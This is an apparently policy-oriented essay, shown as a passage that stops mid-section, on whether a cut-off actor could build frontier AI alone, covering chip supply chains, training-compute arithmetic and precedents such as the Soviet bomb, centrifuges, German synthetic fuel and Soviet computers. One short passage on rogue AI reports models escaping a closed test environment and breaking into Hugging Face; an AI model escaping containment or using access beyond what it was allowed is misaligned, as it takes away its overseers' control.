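# Can a cut-off actor build frontier AI from domestic resources alone?

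## What frontier AI takes to build, and what being cut off means

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence models that exist at a given date. A few companies, nearly all of them American, build these models by running enormous calculations on specialised chips. The supply chain for these chips spans the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and no country owns all of it. Since 2019 the United States and its partners have used that fact against China through export controls, which are legal limits on selling specified goods, services or know-how abroad. How much such controls can achieve depends on what a cut-off actor could do with its own resources. An actor, which may be a state, a group or even an AI system, is cut off when others deny it some or all foreign goods, services and know-how. The extreme case is autarky, in which an actor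 imports nothing.

A frontier model requires AI chips, the memory that feeds them, electricity, training data, algorithms and skilled people. Electricity comes largely from domestic sources, and China is better placed to supply it than its rivals. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that by 2030 China will have enough available power for 280 gigawatts of data centres running American hardware, more than double the American figure. Chinese chips need about 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, so with them that power would support the equivalent of roughly 110 gigawatts, still enough to match the United States. American developers, by contrast, wait for grid connections and look to partners such as Japan for generating and transmission equipment.

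Data and algorithms cross borders easily. Anyone with an internet connection can collect text, researchers publish many of their methods, and Chinese developers in particular release open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone may download. A follower can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, though this too is a foreign input. Talent is more closely tied to hardware. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, traces China's talent gap to its shortage of computing power. Goujon and colleagues explain that a laboratory with few chips runs few experiments, so its researchers learn less and the best of them leave for laboratories with more chips. Almost every state, including the United States, depends on foreign suppliers for the remaining inputs, chips and memory.

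### The chip supply chain, step by step

An AI processor is several pieces of silicon in one package. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, distinguishes the logic die, which does the arithmetic, from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that hold the data close by. Both sit on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon whose dense copper wiring carries data between them.

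The work starts with engineers at firms such as Nvidia, who lay out billions of transistors using electronic design automation software. Almost all of this software comes from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and Siemens EDA, the American-based arm of a German group.

A cut-off actor also needs chipmaking machines, above all those for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process, or process node, in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean denser transistors. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines shine light through a layer of water and can reach about the 7 nm node if the chipmaker exposes the same layer of the chip repeatedly. The densest chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells EUV machines. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese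 DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, ASML also holds 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine needs more than 100,000 components. The German firm Carl Zeiss makes the EUV optics in a subsidiary that works only for ASML, and another German firm, Trumpf, supplies lasers. Replacing ASML therefore means replacing a good deal of European precision engineering, which is one reason the AI Futures Project anchors its forecast for a commercial Chinese EUV machine in the late 2030s.

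Other machines deposit, etch, clean and inspect the layers of a chip. The leading makers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chinese toolmakers have advanced further in these machines than in lithography, but foreign firms still hold about three quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment, according to Goujon and colleagues.

Materials are a chokepoint, a step that so few suppliers control that they can deny it to others, both for China and for countries that depend on China. Japan is the main source of advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern, and the AI Futures Project puts Chinese producers' share below 1% even for the resists that DUV machines use. Further upstream, other countries depend on China. Goujon and colleagues report that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic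 minerals and controls about 79% of the production of germanium, which goes into the fibre-optic cable that data centres use in huge quantities. Toolmakers also need Chinese magnets and tungsten. New rare-earth mines outside China take around eight years to open, so the US would face a long wait for new supply if it were cut off from China.

Taiwan dominates wafer fabrication, the making of the logic dies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has more than 11 times as much capacity below 7 nm as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and SMIC, its leading contract chipmaker, together have at 7 nm. TSMC and Samsung are already moving most of their advanced capacity to 2 nm and below. Raw capacity also overstates a weaker chipmaker's usable output, because yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, falls steeply as dies grow larger.

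Only three firms make HBM. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung hold roughly 85% of the market, and the American firm Micron holds the rest. Packaging, which TSMC also dominates, then joins memory to logic. A single logic die can measure at most about 850 square millimetres, so designers must put several side by side to fit more computing power in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, for example, combines two large dies with eight stacks of HBM.

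The last requirement is a data centre. One on the scale of a gigawatt takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest known, it reports, is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with computing power equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a model that first shipped in 2022. Of all AI computing power delivered since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Data centres also need software to keep thousands of chips working together. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* counts this as one of China's two main bottlenecks, along with chipmaking equipment, because the programs that run Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's.

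A surplus at one step does not make up for a shortage at another. A country with abundant electricity and a large stock of logic dies still cannot make frontier AI processors if it has no high-bandwidth memory to package with them.

### How much computing a frontier model takes

Analysts measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The basic relation is simple:

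training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice, since they spend much of their time waiting for data. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second. At 35% utilisation over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it contributes 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6, which is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would therefore need about 330,000 H100s.

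The example is realistic. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, a New York Times article in Italian translation, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations, more than fifty million times as many as the company's first GPT model needed in 2018. The figure is an estimate because the large developers do not publish the details. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong essay, suggests 1.3 × 10^27 operations for the largest model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. That would raise the number of H100s in the example to about 430,000.

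Real developers need fewer chips, for two reasons. They increasingly calculate with less precise 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. At that precision, *My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, calculates that 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers also have newer chips. OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Each of these chips performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the older 16-bit precision. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them would need about 130 days for 10^27 FLOP, or about half that at 8-bit precision, so the published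 figures are consistent with each other. The best estimate for the largest runs of late 2026 is about 10^27 FLOP, perhaps a third more.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with costs rising 3.5-fold a year. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold for compute. Bhatia's figures imply that compute for OpenAI's models has grown more slowly, rising nearly fiftyfold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and Astra in September 2026, or about threefold a year. The LessWrong forecast of 2 × 10^28 FLOP for 2028 falls between these two trends.

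Fivefold growth may also not last. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Training compute can grow faster than that stock only while developers devote a larger share of it to a single run or let the run last longer. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, Epoch AI finds, but beyond roughly nine months they stop being worthwhile, because a developer does better to wait for improved chips and methods. A cut-off actor might choose longer runs, because it loses less by continuing to use old chips if no better ones are coming. Over nine months, the example's 10^27 FLOP would take only about 120,000 H100s.

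Frontier AI takes more computing power than the formula suggests. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* points out that training compute covers only the final run, not the experiments that come before it. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2025 was about $9 billion. Running the finished model for users takes still more chips.

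### Who might be cut off, and from what

A large industrial power is the strongest candidate for building frontier AI alone, and in practice this means China. Goujon and colleagues call it the only nation with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency; the United States relies on allies at nearly every step. That judgement is about potential, and at present China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions of the semiconductor supply chain, according to Epoch AI research summarised by Stewart (2026) in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

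A small sanctioned state such as North Korea has territory, power stations and a government that can command resources, but no advanced chip factory and no home market that could pay for one. It would realistically have to get chips made elsewhere.

A hidden project is one that a government or company runs in secret. It may be legally allowed to buy everything it needs, but each large purchase risks exposing it. The 330,000 H100s in the example would be hard to hide because they would draw about 500 megawatts, enough to power roughly half a million American homes.

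A rogue AI system, one that acts outside its developers' control, has no factories, territory or legal standing, though it may have a great deal of technical knowledge. Goujon and colleagues mention an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But such a break-in only gives access to existing computers, which somebody else can switch off.

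An actor can be cut off to different degrees. In the mildest case, others deny it only the best tools and products. China in 2026 is near this point. It has never received an EUV machine, and American rules ban sales of HBM to it. But the AI Futures Project reports that Chinese firms imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. They can still buy one older model of immersion DUV machine from ASML.

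A stricter embargo covers all goods, including spare parts and servicing. This makes a large difference because chipmaking machines need constant upkeep from the firms that built them. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to end servicing and spare parts for controlled machines in Chinese factories. Goujon and colleagues expect that machines without this support would degrade and eventually fail. Under such an embargo, the actor's existing factories gradually lose capacity, and it has to run replacement programmes just to maintain output.

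The most severe isolation also cuts off sources of knowledge: papers, open models and experienced staff. Staff matter most for tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. People inside China's EUV project said that their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, a small panel of seven industry experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. But nobody can withdraw what is already public. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before it settled on tin droplets, so every later entrant knows to start with tin. A ban on knowledge therefore mainly restricts access to new findings. No one has imposed such a ban on China, but a hidden project may cut itself off from some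 knowledge because it cannot recruit openly.

China's recent progress is therefore evidence about the mildest degree of isolation. Using it to predict what China could do under a full embargo would be a mistake, and would probably overestimate China's capabilities, even if a full embargo also prompted a greater effort.

### A fixed level or a moving one

The delay that isolation causes also depends on the actor's goal. It may want to reach a fixed level of capability, such as a model as good as GPT-6 Astra, whenever it can, or it may want to keep up with the leader.

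A fixed level of training compute or performance gets easier to reach over time. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The price of a given level of performance is also falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology, according to research summarized by Stewart. A cut-off actor benefits from only part of this price drop. It cannot buy the better foreign chips, whose performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, but it benefits from better algorithms as long as papers and open models still reach it.

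Keeping up is a different task, and its natural measure is the lag: the number of years since the leader stood where the follower stands now. If the leader's compute grows at a steady rate, then

lag = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(leader's yearly growth factor)

Suppose the leader can manage a run of 10^27 FLOP and the follower one of 10^26, and the leader's runs grow fivefold a year while the follower's grow 2.5-fold. The follower starts 1.4 years behind. After two and a half years, it meets the fixed goal of 10^27. After three years, it reaches 1.6 × 10^27, but the leader has reached 1.25 × 10^29, and the lag has almost doubled to 2.7 years. If the leader's runs grow only threefold a year, the same follower starts 2.1 years behind and is 2.6 years behind after three years.

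An actor that lags in compute need not lag as much in capability. American firms spent ten times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2025, yet Goujon and colleagues read Epoch AI's index of general capability as showing that Chinese models have trailed American ones by only three to fourteen months since 2023. Chinese developers used efficient methods of their own, but they also relied on smuggled chips, rented foreign computers and distillation from American models. Stricter isolation would put those last three at risk.

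## Fixed targets reached alone: atomic bombs and synthetic fuel

Isolated states have reached some very demanding technical goals, and in the clearest cases the goal did not change while they worked towards it. A bomb tested in 1964 only had to do what the bombs of 1945 had done, and petrol made from coal only had to run existing petrol engines. These cases are the best evidence of what a cut-off actor can achieve when its target is fixed, but the strength of that evidence depends on how cut off each state really was.

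### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States dropped two on Japan. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviets to need up to twenty years because he believed that they had hardly any uranium and that their industry was too backward. In July 1949, weeks before the test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

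Espionage explains part of the error. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the historian David Holloway's research in Soviet archives, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on a sketch of the American bomb with its components and important dimensions. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer also spied at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and that his role stayed hidden for 70 years. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet programme, wrote that the stolen material let his side skip much laborious research. He could not tell his colleagues where it came from, so he proposed promising lines of work in seminars and let them do the physics themselves.

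The best estimates, according to Carnegie Quarterly, are that the Soviets would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. That would have been six or seven years after the summer of 1945, instead of four. The estimate is a counterfactual, but the Soviet hydrogen bomb lends it some support, because Soviet scientists developed that weapon independently. Even without spies, the Soviets would have known after Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and no embargo could have kept that information from them.

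Isolation caused only part of the four-year gap. Soviet leaders had good reports on the Manhattan Project during the war but did little about them. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were disinformation meant to trick the Soviet Union into wasting money. It was only after Nagasaki that Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked.

Kurchatov had a sketch of a bomb but still needed the fissile material to put in it. To produce it, the Soviet Union had to build reactors, chemical plants and closed towns in a country that the war had wrecked. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the programme. The Kirkus review of Holloway's book mentions hundreds of thousands of prisoners labouring in the uranium mines and elsewhere, with an appalling record of health and safety.

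Uranium was a bottleneck at first. According to The New York Review of Books, Soviet physicists during the war had two kinds of reactor to choose from but lacked the heavy water for one and enough uranium for the other. The Soviets solved this problem by conquest. In 1945 their search teams found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, and the physicist Yuli Khariton later recalled Kurchatov saying that this had saved about a year. Mines in occupied eastern Germany and in Czechoslovakia then provided much of the ore for the early programme while geologists searched Central Asia. Groves had been roughly right about how much uranium the Soviets had in 1945 but had not allowed for what they could seize. A cut-off actor that could not take uranium from occupied territory would have waited longer.

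### China after the Soviet withdrawal

China began its bomb programme in 1955, relying on the Soviet Union, whose engineers helped design and equip its uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb, but it withdrew the promise in June 1959 and recalled its specialists in the summer of 1960. Chinese scientists named their bomb project 596, after the year and month when the promise was withdrawn, and tested a device in October 1964.

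Real isolation therefore lasted about four years, and it began with a partly equipped plant and physicists who had trained in the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts nine years from the project's launch, which was still three years ahead of the original target date. A Carnegie Endowment review of his work (2013) gives about half a decade, which makes sense only if the count starts near the break with Moscow.

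Hymans gives most of the credit to the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected technical experts from political interference. The project succeeded shortly before Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, which sent leading scientists and engineers to work on farms and stalled China's unfinished nuclear submarine project. Hymans argues that if Nie had kept to the original schedule instead of beating it, China would probably not have had a bomb until well into the 1970s. China was very poor, but lack of money did not stop the project. John Lewis and Xue Litai's history *China Builds the Bomb* puts the cost at about two years of the national defence budget, some of it spent during a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

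### Centrifuge programmes in twenty countries

Two great powers are a small sample, and both spent without restraint. There is more evidence on uranium enrichment, a step toward a bomb that raises the share of the isotope weapons need. During the war, the Manhattan Project looked at gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes, but gave them up because they kept breaking down. It chose a far more expensive process, as the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* recounts. Within a generation, small groups of engineers in many countries had working centrifuges.

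*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines how they did it, drawing on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. This breadth improves the evidence, because public accounts of centrifuge programmes draw heavily on the few that became scandals.

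Fourteen of the twenty countries developed, without foreign assistance, centrifuges suitable for making weapons. Kemp gives this figure in his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a collection of essays on nuclear policy. Jenkins gives thirteen in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, but Kemp's own count is the better authority. Seventeen of the twenty started with small, simple machines that export controls do not effectively cover.

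The programmes were also small and quick. Those with known dates took an average of 25 months, plus or minus about 11, to develop a basic machine ready for mass production. The American and British teams of 1960 started with essentially no relevant knowledge, never had more than 15 technical staff each, and finished in about 15 months. Australia's programme was the slowest of the independent ones and took almost six years, but it began with three people and never employed more than six.

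These numbers describe centrifuge programmes, and most of the countries that built centrifuges never went on to build nuclear weapons. "Without foreign assistance" here means without specialised goods or hands-on help; the countries still had access to outside knowledge and general trade. Around 1960 the US government published reports on the Soviet design by an engineer who had worked on it as a prisoner of war, and almost all the later programmes began from them. Their engineers could also buy ordinary metalworking tools. Kemp's study is therefore strong evidence that a state can do without suppliers once the basic design is public, but much weaker evidence about a state that has to rediscover the design.

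Kemp concludes that controls on the supply of technology stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s. The United States was already attempting such controls in 1954, when it stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, as documents released by the National Security Archive (2015) show. Kemp's explanation for their decline matters for other technologies too. He writes that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static", while states' own capabilities have steadily grown (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). Fixed technical requirements eventually stop being an obstacle to states whose capabilities keep growing.

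He does not call for an end to controls. Controls still make a programme more laborious, because the state must develop and debug everything itself, and they limit access to high-performance centrifuges. So even for the most widely copied nuclear technology, controls work better on the advanced version than on the basic one.

### Why many programmes still failed

Hymans finds that recent bomb projects have gone more slowly than early ones, the opposite of what we would expect if building a bomb had become much easier. He counts seventeen projects with a clear commitment from the top leadership. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote in 2013, and those three took about seventeen years.

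The states that failed were on average richer at the start of their projects than the states that succeeded, so a shortage of money does not explain the pattern. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. Libya bought the equipment for a complete enrichment plant from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates. Hymans blames management, arguing that in states where one ruler dominates weak institutions, political leaders interfere in technical decisions and promote loyal people over competent ones. In Argentina, for example, President Juan Perón gave the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter a secret laboratory on an island, then announced a breakthrough in nuclear fusion that had not happened.

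The explanation is plausible, but seventeen cases are too few to settle it. The most capable states tended to build their bombs first, so the projects after 1970 were bound to include more weak ones, however they were managed. The theory also has trouble explaining the Soviet Union and China, which built bombs under domineering rulers. Hymans answers that their bomb scientists had unusual autonomy, which may be true but makes the theory harder to test. He argues convincingly that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 does not explain the slowdown, because inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown had started long before then.

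Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their titles suggest. Kemp accepts that a state must know how to run a research programme, and names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states that did not. He is mostly writing about centrifuges, for which a dozen good engineers may be enough, while Hymans is writing about finished weapons, which require many such groups to work together for years. A frontier AI programme that had to make its own chips would be far more like building a finished weapon.

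Pakistan's bomb bears on both arguments. In 1975 Khan, who then worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, stole designs and information about suppliers. Pakistan used them to buy parts and materials across Europe, and eventually built a bomb, which it first tested in 1998. Kemp thinks the purchases probably slowed Pakistan down, and Alexander Montgomery agrees in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. The stolen plans were incomplete and described a complicated machine that its European owners had already abandoned. They also lacked the designers' tacit knowledge, such as why they had preferred one material to another. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine of its own and spent six years on the stolen design, compared with an average of about two years for independent programmes that used simple designs.

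That comparison slightly favours the path Pakistan did not take, because a country that struggled with foreign drawings might also have been slower than average without them. The purchases also depended on foreign suppliers whom other governments could watch, a disadvantage that is easier to document. Intelligence agencies followed Khan's network to his later customers and intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003 by tracking parts from the factory. Independent programmes gave them much less to follow. The Soviet Union opened its first large centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States did not learn of it until the Russians disclosed it 34 years later.

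Montgomery, a political scientist writing in 2025, extends the argument to newer technologies. A recipient who obtains a device or a digital file still has to put it into use and fit it into a larger system while opponents look for ways to stop the effort. At least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002 had limited success. Montgomery expects 3-D printing to run into the same obstacles, because skill with the machines and materials is harder to transfer than files, and he finds no evidence that it has made the spread of weapons more likely. His remarks on AI mostly concern tools for spotting suspicious sites. He leaves open whether a capable model could replace some of the experienced engineers a cut-off programme lacks.

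### Petrol from coal

Germany's synthetic fuel industry is a better test than a bomb programme of whether an isolated country can produce at scale, because it had to supply a whole war economy, while a bomb programme can succeed with a handful of devices.

Germany had abundant coal but very little oil. Before Hitler came to power, German chemists had worked out two ways of turning coal into oil. Friedrich Bergius treated coal with hydrogen at high pressure. Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch turned coal into a gas, then used a catalyst to make liquid fuel from it. The chemical company IG Farben started commercial production by the Bergius route in 1927 at Leuna, on the site of a wartime ammonia works where its engineers already had experience with high-pressure equipment. The plant lost money as world oil prices fell. In December 1933 Hitler's government rescued it with a contract that guaranteed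 sales and a profit.

In 1936 Hitler demanded self-sufficiency in fuel within eighteen months, but the industry never achieved it. In 1938 Germany still imported about 60% of its oil from overseas, and synthetic fuel covered roughly a fifth of its needs. The British blockade of 1939 ended the overseas supply. By 1943 synthetic plants provided about half of a larger total supply, including nearly all the aviation petrol, and Romanian oil supplied much of the rest. Synthetic output peaked in early 1944, more than ten years after the contract and seventeen years after Leuna opened.

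Estimates of the cost of synthetic fuel range from about twice the price of imported petrol to more than four times, depending on the year and how import duties are treated. No private company would have built the industry at those costs. The plants also used steel, coal and skilled workers that the rest of the German arms industry wanted.

Synthetic fuel replaced Germany's dependence on tankers with dependence on a few dozen large, fixed and very visible factories. American bombers attacked Leuna and other large plants on 12 May 1944 and kept returning. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official inquiry after the war, found that synthetic production fell from an average of 359,000 tons a month in the four months before the attacks to 24,000 tons in September. Aviation petrol production fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany put as many as 350,000 people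 to work on repairs and new underground plants, and output recovered somewhat in the autumn before it collapsed for good.

South Africa also made synthetic fuel, but in peacetime. The state-backed company Sasol began to make fuel from coal in 1955 and opened two much larger plants in the early 1980s, after Arab producers had embargoed the country and the revolution in Iran had ended its main supply of crude. At their peak, the plants met roughly a third to a half of the country's demand for liquid fuel. They have run for decades, which shows that synthetic fuel production can last beyond a wartime emergency. But Sasol was less isolated than Germany had been. It started with German and American process technology, and the American engineering company Fluor managed much of the construction of the later plants. South Africa also kept buying crude through middlemen. President P. W. Botha said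 in 1986 that the country had paid 22 billion rand more for oil between 1973 and 1984 than it normally would have.

### Olson's argument that no import is indispensable

The economist Mancur Olson offered a general reason to expect results like these. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), a study of British food supplies in the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, he concluded that people are mistaken to call particular goods essential. An economy needs calories or transport, and it can usually get them in several ways, though at greater expense. Before 1914 Britain imported about four fifths of its wheat, and in 1917 German admirals expected submarines to force it to make peace within months. Instead the British ploughed up pasture, milled more of each grain into flour, stretched bread with other crops and fed less grain to animals. Germany went hungry first, although it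 had grown most of its own food before the war.

A simple formula shows how low the price can be. If a country spends a share *m* of its national income on an import, and the home-made substitute costs *k* times as much, then keeping up the same supply takes an extra

cost = *m* × (*k* − 1)

of national income. With an import worth 1% of income and a substitute four times as expensive, the loss is 3%. A government at war can bear that easily.

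Olson also applied the idea to strategic bombing, and the German war economy is a fair test of it. In 1943 American planners targeted the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt because nearly every machine uses bearings and few factories made them. The raids did heavy damage, but the Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production, because German manufacturers used up stocks, redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings, moved production elsewhere and bought from Sweden. A year later the same economy, under the same managers, could not compensate for the loss of its fuel plants.

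The difference shows where Olson's argument no longer holds. Synthetic fuel was already a substitute, and the next-best one, wood gas, could power lorries but not fighter aircraft, so *k* was effectively infinite for fighters. The formula also compares two settled states of the economy and leaves out the months or years between them, when a country may run out of stocks and lose a war.

The argument also depends on the substitute using resources the country already has. British farmers had land, ploughs and seed, but a country denied advanced chips may also lack the lithography machines to make its own, and the optics to make those machines, so every substitute requires another. The costs may still be finite, but the delays add up wherever one step has to wait for another.

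### Why these targets were within reach

Because the target was fixed, the followers could copy an earlier design. The Soviets had a better bomb design of their own by 1949, but they tested a copy of the American bomb first because they knew it worked. The copied design was four years old, but it was enough to end the American monopoly. A state trying to keep up with its rivals in AI would gain nothing comparable from a four-year-old model.

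These programmes never had to make a difficult product in large quantities. A bomb needs exotic material, but only kilograms of it, so the Soviets could accept enormous waste per kilogram. Fuel is needed in millions of tons, but the German plants used chemistry that IG Farben had already run commercially, and an engine tolerates some variation in its petrol. AI processors pose both problems, because a frontier training run needs them by the hundred thousand and a factory has to print each one almost without error.

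A government's willingness to ignore cost would also help it build frontier AI. If a domestic chip costs four times as much as a foreign one for the same computing power, a developer with a fixed budget gets a quarter of the compute. By the lag formula, that puts it log 4 ÷ log 5, or about 0.9 years, behind a leader whose training runs grow fivefold a year, and about 1.3 years behind one whose runs grow threefold. A government that pays the difference, as Germany did for petrol, can remove this part of the lag. But the calculation assumes that the domestic chip stays four times as expensive. If foreign chips improve faster than domestic ones, the multiple and the subsidy rise every year, a problem that neither Stalin's physicists nor the managers of Leuna faced.

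## Copying a technology that keeps advancing: Soviet and East German computers, Chinese jet engines

Countries that built bombs and synthetic fuel plants had fixed targets, but the Soviet bloc spent more than twenty years under an embargo copying Western computers and chips that kept improving. Its record is therefore the closest precedent for an attempt to build frontier AI alone. Central planning slowed the bloc more than necessary, which makes building alone look harder than it is, but smuggling and legal purchases gave the bloc outside help, which makes it look easier.

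### CoCom and the decision to copy IBM

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, coordinated the embargo. The United States and its West European allies set it up in Paris in 1949, and Japan joined in 1952. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed on lists of goods that none would sell to communist countries without the consent of the rest, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. Their strictness depended on the politics of the day. Roesler (2002), in *Die Wirtschaft der DDR*, a short history of the East German economy, dates a marked tightening in high technology to the mid-1970s. CoCom dissolved in 1994.

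Soviet engineers had designed their own computers since the 1950s, some of them very good, but the designs were incompatible with one another and had little software. IBM's System/360, launched in 1964, was a family of small and large machines that all ran the same programs. The Soviet Union announced its own family in 1967. Two years later Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project, called Ryad (Russian for "series"), and the partners apparently then decided to copy IBM.

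The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) attributes the choice of IBM's design mainly to a wish to avoid risk. The design had already succeeded, other Western manufacturers had adapted it, and plenty of software and documentation was available. The bloc copied the architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that a program relies on, but had to build it with its own components. IBM's technical documents, some public and some proprietary, helped the engineers more than the IBM machines they obtained. But the engineers still needed adequate components, and Soviet and East German teams had failed to implement IBM's architecture before 1969 because their circuits were not good enough.

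The copies also varied in their compatibility with IBM software. Hungarian engineers could not get an IBM program to run on one of the smaller Soviet models, while an East German model ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble.

### A lag of three to ten years, and a much larger gap in volume

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment the agency has since released, estimated how far the Soviet Union trailed the United States. It mostly compared when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

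| Technology | Soviet lag in years |
|---|---|
| Memory chips (random-access) | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| Large software systems | 5–10 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 |

The supercomputer figure is based on the delivery of the first American commercial machine in 1976 and the CIA's expectation that the Soviets would not have an equivalent before 1985.

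Both generations of Ryad mainframes arrived seven to eight years after the IBM machines they copied, so Soviet engineers, though still behind, were improving their product about as fast as IBM was. The CIA acknowledged this progress but judged that the West and Japan had advanced faster. It expected the American lead to grow by another one to three years by 1986.

First-delivery dates also understate how far behind a follower is, because a single working machine is enough to set the date. The CIA thought that, taking quantity, quality and price into account, ordinary Soviet mainframe users were about four years further behind than the table shows. The difference was greatest in microprocessors. Companies in the non-Communist world shipped more than 60 million of them in 1983, and the CIA suspected, on fragmentary evidence, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower, which would be about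 60,000 to 600,000 chips.

Low production volume was partly a cause of the lag as well as a result of it. Every chip that fails inspection is evidence of a fault in the process, so a factory that makes millions of chips soon learns which steps ruin the most. American manufacturers explained their own high yields this way. A factory with low output learns more slowly, so its yield stays low, its chips stay expensive, and it has less reason to expand.

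Later research put a number on this effect. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied memory chips and found that the cost of a chip fell by about 20% with each doubling of a firm's cumulative output. That implies

follower's unit cost ÷ leader's unit cost = (leader's cumulative output ÷ follower's)^0.32

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's output would pay about 4.4 times as much per chip, and one with a thousandth about nine times as much, even with the same machines and equally good engineers. Irwin and Klenow also found that firms learn from the output of rivals, including foreign ones, though much less than from their own. A cut-off actor would lose part of that benefit.

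Soviet designers worked around their factories' weaknesses. Many of their microprocessors were "bit-slice" devices, which split a processor's work among several simple chips. A Western firm would put that work on a single chip, which is cheaper and more reliable but harder to manufacture. Western firms did not use bit-slice designs with the most common kind of transistor because they were inefficient.

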